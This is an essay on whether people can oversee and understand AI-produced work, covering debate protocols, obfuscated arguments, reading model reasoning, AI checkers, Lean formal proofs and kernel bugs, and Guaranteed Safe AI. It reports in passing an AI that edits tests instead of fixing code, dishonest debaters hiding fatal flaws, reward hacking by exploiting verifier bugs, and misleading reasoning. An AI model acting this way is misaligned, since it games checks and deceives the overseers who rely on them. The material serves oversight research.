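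These studies mostly measured people's verdicts rather than their understanding. Carro and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding in one of the 2026 experiments, where judges read a debate about one claim and then chose between two others on the same general topic. Of the judges, 58 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the difference could be due to chance. No one has yet shown that debate helps people understand a subject as well as judge a claim about it.

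### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob beat Alice over the primes because he could always tell which half contained the error. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in their tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them at the time.

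For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both systems can use a quick test to find out that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of the ranges contains a factor. To identify which one, he would have to factorise the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He picks a range more or less at random, the judge finds nothing wrong with it, and Alice wins even though she lied.

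Researchers could prevent this by making Alice write out her whole argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when its own reasoning is short. The 60,000 pages of prose that Alpöge drafted with Claude give an idea of the difficulty.

In prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim for which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim until the judge can settle it. Her reward increases with the error in his estimate.

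Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither system can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten points and she gains little. If she splits that claim into ten and hides the flaw again, he will be off by about one point. She can no longer gain from a flaw that she can't find. The researchers prove that an honest Bob can, on average, avoid losing to her with not much more computing power than she has.

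The drawback is that Alice can lose with a true claim if errors in only a few of its parts would reverse it. Li and colleagues explain why with an example about published papers, which they use to introduce a simpler and stronger method. Suppose Alice claims a drug works because 66 of its 99 studies support it. If most studies don't in fact support the drug, at most 49 do, so she is misreporting at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he will catch her about 96 per cent of the time. But if she claims that exactly 50 of the 99 support it, one misreported study is enough to reverse the result, and he might have to check all 50 to find it.

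In their method, Bob can therefore challenge one of Alice's smaller claims, or he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Both systems then do best by being honest on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgement only by asking people questions can do substantially better on these problems.

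This restriction matters for mathematics because a long proof in prose is about as sensitive as an argument can be. One false step among hundreds may ruin it. Debate will be of little use unless Bob can find the bad step himself, as he could when counting primes. Debate suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as whether a drug works. A kernel is good at checking the long chains of reasoning that debate handles badly, provided someone has formalised them.

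The theory also assumes that the judge answers the final question correctly, and the experiments show how often people don't. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute set out how debate could help show that a very capable system is safe. They say this still requires, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input, and even with these they expect debate to be enough only where the stakes are low. There is some evidence that debate helps in actual training. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first sign that training with debate makes models less likely to earn reward by cheating than standard training by AI feedback does.

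### Proposals that aim at more than a verdict

Some researchers want debate to give people understanding as well as a correct verdict. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debates between AI systems with a human moderator, hopes that every answer people rely on will trace back to a setting in which a person fully understood why it was correct. People would then use the AI system as a tool for reaching that understanding and would hardly have to defer to it. Nobody in the prime-counting example reaches that understanding.

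In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim and co-authors propose a different approach, agentic interpretability, in which a model helps its user understand it. Interpretability researchers usually study a model without its help. Here, the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this over a long conversation to help them build an accurate picture of the model. If the user has mentioned that they know nothing about gravitational waves, for example, the model takes that into account when it explains something that depends on them. Kim and co-authors call the result a "mutual mental model", because the user and the model each form a picture of the other.

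An overseer who understood a model accurately could predict where it would go wrong, and so would know which parts of its work to examine. Debate doesn't give the judge this understanding, because the judge learns about one disputed claim at a time. But agentic interpretability relies more on the model's honesty than debate does. A model that knows what its user misunderstands can more easily mislead them, and there is no opponent to object. Agentic interpretability therefore seems better suited to teaching people about systems they already have some reason to trust than to catching one that is lying.

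Overseers can also read a model's reasoning, since many models write out their steps in ordinary language before they answer. If a model writes that it can't fix a program and will edit the tests instead, an overseer can stop it without understanding the program. The overseer only has to understand what the model is trying to do, which is often much simpler than the work itself. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, each AI debater had a private space for notes that the judge never saw. An overseer who reads reasoning would read those notes as well as the arguments.

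The notes are useful only if they show how the model reached its answer, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models often give misleading explanations of their reasoning. Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor. Even when people can read each line of the reasoning, the whole may be too long for anyone to follow, so this method doesn't guarantee understanding.

Debate requires developers to train systems to break an argument down until a person can judge the disputed part. Agentic interpretability requires them to train systems to teach people about the systems themselves. To keep reasoning readable, developers may mainly have to avoid rewarding models in ways that make the reasoning less honest or harder to read. None of these proposals requires a model to explain all its work to every user.

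### Leaving the checking to AI

If people are such unreliable judges, it may be better to have AI systems check each other. They can read everything, they don't tire, and developers can train them for the job. The research organisation Transluce takes this approach. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about its work, argues that oversight can keep pace with AI's abilities if specialised agents learn from huge amounts of safety data. *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* reports that a small model trained only to write explanations wrote better ones than the much larger GPT-4. If that holds more widely, developers could build a checker that is excellent at finding faults but not generally powerful, and therefore less dangerous than the system it checks.

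AI judges have already been more accurate than people in some tests. Rahman and colleagues also gave the debates about COVID-19 to AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs. The AI judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

The 2026 experiments were less favourable. With no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss each debate. When three copies of the same model disagreed, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.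 This reversal was clear with seven judges but could be chance with three.

The make-up of a panel matters because checkers may miss the same flaws. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of serious flaws. If their misses are roughly independent, about 10 serious flaws in 1,000 will get past both, but if they are copies with the same weaknesses, 100 will. Their reports look equally reassuring in both cases, so somebody has to find out whether the checkers share weaknesses.

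The main reply to the case for AI checkers is that people can hand over the checking, but someone must still judge the checkers. Recchia and colleagues call this difficulty a "dependency trap", because people want AI's help where their own judgement is unreliable, but need that judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable. This problem doesn't arise in the same way for Lean's kernel, which is small and follows fixed rules. An AI checker that decides whether a flood defence is safe or a research paper is honest has no fixed rules, and nobody can read through it to see how it decides.

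People can still test a checker without understanding everything it checks. They can plant a flaw in a sound piece of work and see whether the checker finds it. To do this they need to know what a serious flaw looks like, but not how to produce the work. The test becomes less informative as AI systems improve, since a flaw that a person could think of may be unlike those that a far more capable system would make or hide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the system being overseen grew stronger. Irving himself said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a checker's results on today's models may be weak evidence of how well it will work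 on later ones.

Handing over the checking could also leave people less able to test the checkers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that each advance in AI demands more of overseers and takes away some of the practice they need. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which people perform increasingly well with AI's help while their own grasp of the work declines. They argue that people must keep some minimum level of understanding to oversee anything. This requirement is more defensible than asking everyone to understand everything, because a hospital or a government could meet it with a few well-trained people who regularly test the checkers and investigate their reports.

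A checker that only accepts or rejects work gives those people a verdict to trust or distrust. If it also names the fault, as Bob did with the library version, they can check for that fault themselves and, over many such cases, learn how often the checker is right. Developers who rely on AI checkers therefore have good reason to train them to raise objections that a person can confirm, even if they never train the original system to explain its work.

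## What a formal check leaves for people to judge

People who hold these three positions disagree first about whether a machine check removes the need for understanding or only changes what people need to understand, since someone still has to know what the code has proved.

Eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide to claims that a computer has checked a theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recommends asking four questions about Lean code, particularly when AI wrote it:

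1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three questions, but the first needs a reader who knows what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

### Reading the statement

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like this theorem at first glance. They state that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false.

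The two lines still compile, because a false statement can be well formed. Anyone who tried to prove this one would soon run into trouble, since the kernel would reject every attempt. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded zero by requiring *a* to be greater than 0, but elsewhere accidentally required it to be less than 1. No whole number meets both conditions, so there are no cases in which the statement could be false, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

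Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, it supplied Lean code with many of them. Buzzard counts 290 results with such code, and for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code would wrongly assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

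A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a statement quickly if all its terms are already in Mathlib, as they are for the Riemann hypothesis, because human experts have checked the library's definitions. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised form, and to understand that statement people have to read some of his own lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state his results and removes conditions to see what each one excludes. Three of the statements concern relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Two of these require the real part of *s* to be strictly greater than 0. They would be false with "greater than or equal to", because some of these functions have a column of zeros where the real part is exactly 0.

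Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement is in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they define the groups on the classification's list, including the sporadic groups, which belong to no family. At a minute a line, reading them would take more than two working weeks. Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

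He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and couldn't be proved. The proof is good evidence against most mistakes, but it wouldn't rule out a definition so loose that every group met it, which would make the theorem trivial.

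### Checking that the code proves it

Checking whether code compiles mostly takes the right equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

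Code that compiles may still prove something other than its headline suggests, for instance if it changes a definition the statement uses. Torres reports that Buzzard recommends a program called Comparator to detect this. Comparator starts from a short, human-readable "challenge" file that contains the statement. According to the copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, it builds this file and the proof in sandboxes, then compares every definition the statement depends on.

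Comparator also checks that the proof uses only axioms from an agreed list. Without this step, a system could prove a theorem by assuming it as an axiom. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that someone might reasonably assume an important earlier result that was too hard to formalise, but thought every axiom made a proof "twice as hard to trust".

For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities made a file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent program confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

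### A readable proof next to a checked one

AI companies often release a theorem with both a paper and Lean code. The code doesn't necessarily confirm the paper's argument, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why that assumption can be wrong in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, starting with a school-level example. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1.

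They wrote a proof that wrongly factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that formula gives −1, but *p*(0) is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. It returned code with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but their original proof is still wrong.

This can happen whenever a system is judged only by whether Lean accepts its translation. A different proof may be easier to write in Lean even when the written proof is correct, and when the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another.

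Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The company described its Lean files as formalisations of the results in its paper. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in Lean are weaker because they need *m* + 5, a difference that arises because the code adds up a different infinite series. Later, the paper bounds an effect of pressure, and the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

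They don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. The code can reach the same theorem through a weaker lemma, as long as the lemma is strong enough for what follows. People who only want to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the discrepancy. But people who want to understand it will read the paper, and they still need referees because the kernel hasn't checked the paper's argument. Translating the Lean proof back into English would give them something closer to the checked argument, but someone would have to confirm that this translation was faithful too.

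AI systems can't yet reliably check whether a translation into formal language is faithful. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts among the year's milestones a Meta project that translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mainly by using other AI systems.

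Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can do this perfectly in general. They imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, then makes an obvious remark about 1/(*n* + 1). If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, it always has a solution, such as *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so the book has defined nothing. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so the translation compiles as a true statement about 0, even though the book's *n* doesn't exist. Deciding which definitions of this kind make sense is harder than the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed no program can do.

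That theorem is about a translator that must succeed on every possible text. It gives little indication of how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers, which rarely define numbers that may not exist. The textbook project is better evidence about current systems.

### What the kernel bugs put in doubt

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians expect this to be true. The Lean kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

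*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what happened. Users can define new types of mathematical object, and the kernel builds further definitions from them. In certain nested definitions, an argument that played no part in constructing the objects disappeared before the kernel had checked it. Someone could put nonsense there and then prove anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

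Bailey's checker, nanoda, did check the argument that the kernel failed to check, but a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. The nanoda bug had already been fixed by then. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

The episode gave people reason to doubt that a proof from an untrusted source was sound just because Lean had accepted it. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could also get past Comparator. Lean also records that an earlier bug, which Patrick Hulin had found that month with GPT-5.6 Sol, could not get past Comparator.

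It gave them much less reason to doubt ordinary proofs. The bug was in the program, and de Moura found no hole in the theory behind it. To trigger it, someone had to write code that sent a specially built definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks what users type. A mathematician wouldn't do this by accident. As for the theory, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that lets people translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean one in the extended set theory too.

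Training makes deliberate exploitation a more serious worry. If a developer rewards a system whenever the kernel accepts its proof, the system can earn the reward for any statement by exploiting a bug like Kumar's. By early December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. For now, a bad formal statement looks like the greater risk. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reached the same view after talking to people who knew Lean better.

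Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of systems like Lean. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that they put too much into the kernel, partly to store complete proofs for other programs to check. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a security-focused AI system to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one he found. These cases are a fair reply to Paulson, although they came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from someone's ordinary work on a theorem.

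Since then Lean's developers have added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless that set theory already contains one. This is partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, which turns it into something a computer can run. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the new version follows the same algorithm. Both versions accepted Alpöge's proof. Anyone who still doubts the result has to suppose that quite a few unrelated programs failed on the same proof.

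### Whether trusting Lean is an appeal to authority

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes results that people have verified in Lean, but he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority." By the standard he takes from Descartes, he doesn't know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

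For most people, he is right about the authority. They haven't run a checker and couldn't judge one by reading its code, so they rely on people like Sutherland and Breitner. But mathematicians relied on each other long before there were proof checkers. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls that they have boasted of absolute certainty ever since David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal steps, yet Nesterov knows of nobody who has submitted an article written that way. They have trusted authors and referees to know that the formal steps exist. Lean is at least an authority that strangers can test. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and Kumar was able to show that the kernel was wrong without anyone's permission.

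Friedman's better argument is that doubting a claim helps the doubter understand it. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists until the argument compels belief. A kernel can fill the sceptic's role, but then nobody gains the understanding that comes from trying to refute the claim. Friedman illustrates this benefit with an example from David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. A reader who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and in failing will come to see why the claim is true.

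People who write formal proofs themselves may gain some understanding of the argument. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems and wanted a formal check. According to slides from Lean, Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the argument "without fully understanding the proof", while Scholze described Lean as an assistant in finding a way through the proof's "thick jungle". That work took a long time. If an AI system formalises a proof overnight, people avoid the work but miss the familiarity with the argument that they would have gained by doing it. The check is just as good a reason to believe the theorem in either case.

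### Asking for proofs about the world

People can correctly confirm that a formal statement matches a problem's official wording and still find that it isn't what they wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows a solution in which an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 used this option. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had wanted to know whether the equations could break down without such a force, and that the force in OpenAI's proof was nothing like one in nature. Three mathematicians soon proved that the method could never work without an external force. In November, researchers announced an AI-assisted proof for a fluid with no external force, but Torres reports that the written version was still incomplete. People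 saw the difference between the problem OpenAI solved and the one most experts cared about because they knew why the problem mattered. Comparator couldn't have shown it to them, since the formal statement was faithful to the official wording.

Outside mathematics, people usually have no official wording to start from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes that AI systems come with something like a checked proof that they are safe. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

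Suppose an AI system controls a town's flood gates. The world model would describe how the river responds to rain, tides and the position of the gates. The specification might require that the chance of water topping the wall in any year stay below one in 1,000. With a proof that the system meets this requirement, the town could use it even if no engineer understood how it decided when to close the gates. This would answer much of the argument that people need to understand AI's work to oversee it, because the town could rely on a formal test instead of someone's judgement.

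One criticism is that people must still understand the model and the specification. If the model leaves out fallen trees that jam a gate, the town can flood even though the proof is valid. If the specification covers only the wall, the system may protect the town by flooding the farms upstream.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses objections of this kind from Andrew Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and others. It defends using formal proof for AI systems that may no longer be safe to deal with directly because they could exploit human psychology. In the discussion of the post, a critic asks how anyone would build a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model broad enough to include everything a person might really do. The model must also be narrow enough to prove something, since one that allows any behavior at all guarantees nothing. The critic suspects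 that the proposal amounts to using such systems only on tasks whose solutions people can formally verify, and asks how much economically valuable work that would cover.

Agustin Martinez Suñe, a supporter, replies to another critic that the specification can limit the probability of harm without guaranteeing zero failures. That helps with uncertainty the model describes, such as how much rain will fall, but not with fallen trees if nobody thought to include them, because the figure of one in 1,000 applies only within the model.

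The approach may still leave people with much less to understand. Engineers have long studied rivers, and they can read and dispute equations for water levels more easily than the numbers inside a neural network. The advantage is smaller for an AI system that advises a government, because its effects depend on how millions of people respond, and nobody has equations for that.

Most of the progress since 2024 has been in reducing the time and labor that proofs take. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long and took 11 days. AI can now do much of the work that comes before verification, but a proof doesn't show whether a model fits the world.

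Software is the most promising place to apply them, because much of what matters is already in the code. One commenter in the same discussion agreed that most of the programme was not ready, but still thought it could improve software security. Results so far are encouraging but show the familiar gaps. *who watches the watchers* describes a night in which Claude attacked a file-compression library that came with a proof of correctness in Lean. After more than 105 million test runs, the most serious fault found was a memory error in Lean's runtime, supporting code that the proof assumed was correct. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a proof about Binder, a component that programs on Android phones use to communicate. The company had to prove its result for a remodelled version of the code, because its tools couldn't yet handle one way the original stores data. Someone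 has to judge whether the two versions match, much as a reader of OpenAI's paper has to judge whether its argument matches the Lean.

### How small the human part can be

*Why Lean?* (2026), a set of notes on formal proof, cites a paper on a tool called Lean Atlas. The paper estimates that if people trust Lean's checking and Mathlib, between 95 and 99 per cent of a body of formal proofs needs no human review. Axiom's classification fits this range, since the 5,600 lines left for review are about 2 per cent of the 250,000 that its statement imports. For Alpöge's proof, the share left for review is roughly one line in a million.

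The share of lines left for people to check matters less than how many there are and how hard they are to judge. One per cent of 17 million lines would be 170,000, far more than anyone could check carefully.

| Formal statement | What people must read in addition to Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing, because Mathlib contains the statement |
| Its generalised form | Part of a twenty-odd-line file |
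| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry | More than 10,000 lines |

Buzzard says the last statement is long because Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions it needs. Experts still have to check those definitions, but once they've done so and added them to the library, later users won't each have to read them again.

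Computers can help people judge whether a formal statement is a faithful translation. A program that tried small numbers would immediately find the fault in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and anyone could confirm that 0 + 0 = 0. *The Twenty Lines* similarly uses Lean to prove what goes wrong when a condition is weakened. Such tests give a reader more than another AI system's assurance that the translation is faithful, but they can't show that the reader has thought of everything the statement should include.

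People who only want to know that a theorem in well-established mathematics is true may need to understand only a few lines. They have to understand more when the definitions are new. For the flood gates, they have to understand the whole model and the specification, and reading them carefully isn't enough, because an engineer could follow every equation and still not know that trees fall into that stretch of the river.

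## Whether opaque proofs can later be understood

People who accept a verified answer for now usually expect somebody to explain it later. Mathematicians have relied on computers in proofs for fifty years, which gives us some history to test this expectation against. That history begins with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976.

### How the four-colour proof works

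In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for a map of England's counties in which no two neighbours matched, and he guessed that the same was true of every map. Regions that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours, and each region has to be in one piece.

Appel and Haken argue by supposing that some maps need five colours and picking one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. They aim to show that this smallest map can't exist.

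Alfred Kempe found part of the argument in 1879. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with four neighbours. Without that country the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for the rest. If the neighbours use at most three colours, a fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise the neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, say in that order around it. Some chains of alternating red and blue countries may start at the red neighbour. If none reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue in the red neighbour and along all its chains frees red. If one does, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side of the chain frees green. In each case four colours are enough for the whole map, so the smallest map that needs five cannot have a country with four neighbours.

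Kempe thought he could deal with five neighbours in the same way, but eleven years later Percy Heawood found that the two colour swaps Kempe needed could interfere with each other. Appel and Haken worked with clusters of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it can't occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. They needed a list of reducible configurations that was also unavoidable, meaning that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of them. This list would prove that no map needs five colours, because the smallest one would have to contain a configuration that can't occur in it.

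To show that their list was unavoidable, they gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12, by Euler's formula. (Each of a cube's six faces has four neighbours and so a charge of 2, and 6 × 2 = 12.) They then moved charge between nearby countries by fixed rules. This keeps the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and they showed that one of their configurations always appears near such a country. They did this part mostly by hand.

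The computer tested reducibility. A ring of countries surrounds each configuration, and the program went through every way of colouring the ring. In the basic test, each colouring must either extend to the configuration inside or become one that does after colour swaps like Kempe's. The smallest configuration, the Birkhoff diamond, has a ring of six countries, which has 31 colourings if one ignores which colour is which. George Birkhoff proved it reducible by hand in 1913. A ring of 14, the largest that Appel and Haken used, has 199,291 colourings. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the number of configurations as 1,936, while Naru News' *What is the four color theorem?* (2026) gives about 1,500, which is closer to the number left after Appel and Haken trimmed the list.

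In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a shorter proof of the four colour theorem using the same approach, with 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. Georges Gonthier formalised that version in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. He wrote the program that tests reducibility inside Coq and proved it correct, so nobody has to trust a separate program. His check settled whether the theorem was true, but it didn't explain why all of the hundreds of cases came out right.

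### Tymoczko's objection and the replies

In a 1979 article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He held that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through all of it and be convinced. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility tests in the theorem's proof. Mathematicians believe the results because a computer program produced them, which Tymoczko considered the kind of evidence an experiment provides. He concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem also accept that mathematics is partly empirical.

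Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius among them called Simon. After proving many results in the usual way, Simon starts to justify some new ones only by saying that he has checked them. Nobody else can follow, but he has always been right, so "Simon says" comes to count as a step in a Martian proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

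Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. On Teller's view, people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, and finding another way to check changes their methods but not their idea of proof.

Edward Swart, who had studied reducible configurations himself, saw no difference in principle between testing cases by computer and by hand, and he thought computers made fewer mistakes in long, tedious checks. But he proposed the word "agnogram" for a result that people have checked as well as they can without reaching the assurance a theorem ought to have. In his view, a long proof by hand could also produce an agnogram.

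Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof relied on empirical evidence, but argued that mathematical proofs had done so long before 1976. Anyone who uses a calculation in a proof has to believe that the method is sound, that the program or procedure follows it, that the person or machine makes no mistakes in calculating, and that the reported result is the one obtained. This is true even of someone who divides all 16 calculator numbers by 37 on paper.

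Tyler Burge defended the opposite conclusion in 1998. He argued that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this applies to computers as well as to people. Someone who learns a theorem from a computer depends on the machine working, but Burge thought this only makes the knowledge possible and need not be part of its justification. On his view, a person could know the four-colour theorem *a priori* without following its proof.

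Teller's distinction has held up best. A kernel is a way of checking, and most mathematicians who accept Alpöge's result do so without changing their idea of a proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) is closer to Tymoczko's view. It describes how earlier technology moved the standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments as well as theory. But Tymoczko and everyone who replied to him were arguing about how people can know that the four colour theorem is true. Thurston wanted to know why four colours are enough, so his complaint about the proof would remain whichever of them was right.

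### Fifty years without a readable proof

No readable proof of the four-colour theorem has appeared, and the latest attempt is even less readable than its predecessors. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) uses more than 8,000 configurations, and now also relies on a computer for most of the proof that they are unavoidable. The researchers write that "no human needs to look at our configurations". The checks took a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. The proof has not been formalised, because a proof assistant would first need a formal account of C++.

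Yet people learned something from it. Earlier proofs established that every map contains at least one reducible configuration. The new one shows that large maps contain many, in proportion to their size, unless certain short loops of countries prevent this. Carsten Thomassen, one of the researchers, compares the configurations to handles for taking hold of a map and starting to colour it. Вильтовский reports in *Математики нашли быстрый способ решить головоломку, над которой бились 174 года* that this makes colouring faster. When a map has ten times as many regions, the new method takes about ten times as long to colour it, whereas the old one took about a hundred times as long. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) credits the work with important new insights into graphs, the networks that mathematicians use to represent maps.

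Appel and Haken gave people a method as well as an answer. Others improved the method, and it led to new facts about maps. People understand the plan of the proof well, and undergraduates can learn it. But people can't explain why a list of reducible configurations should ever be long enough to be unavoidable, except by saying that a computer found one that is.

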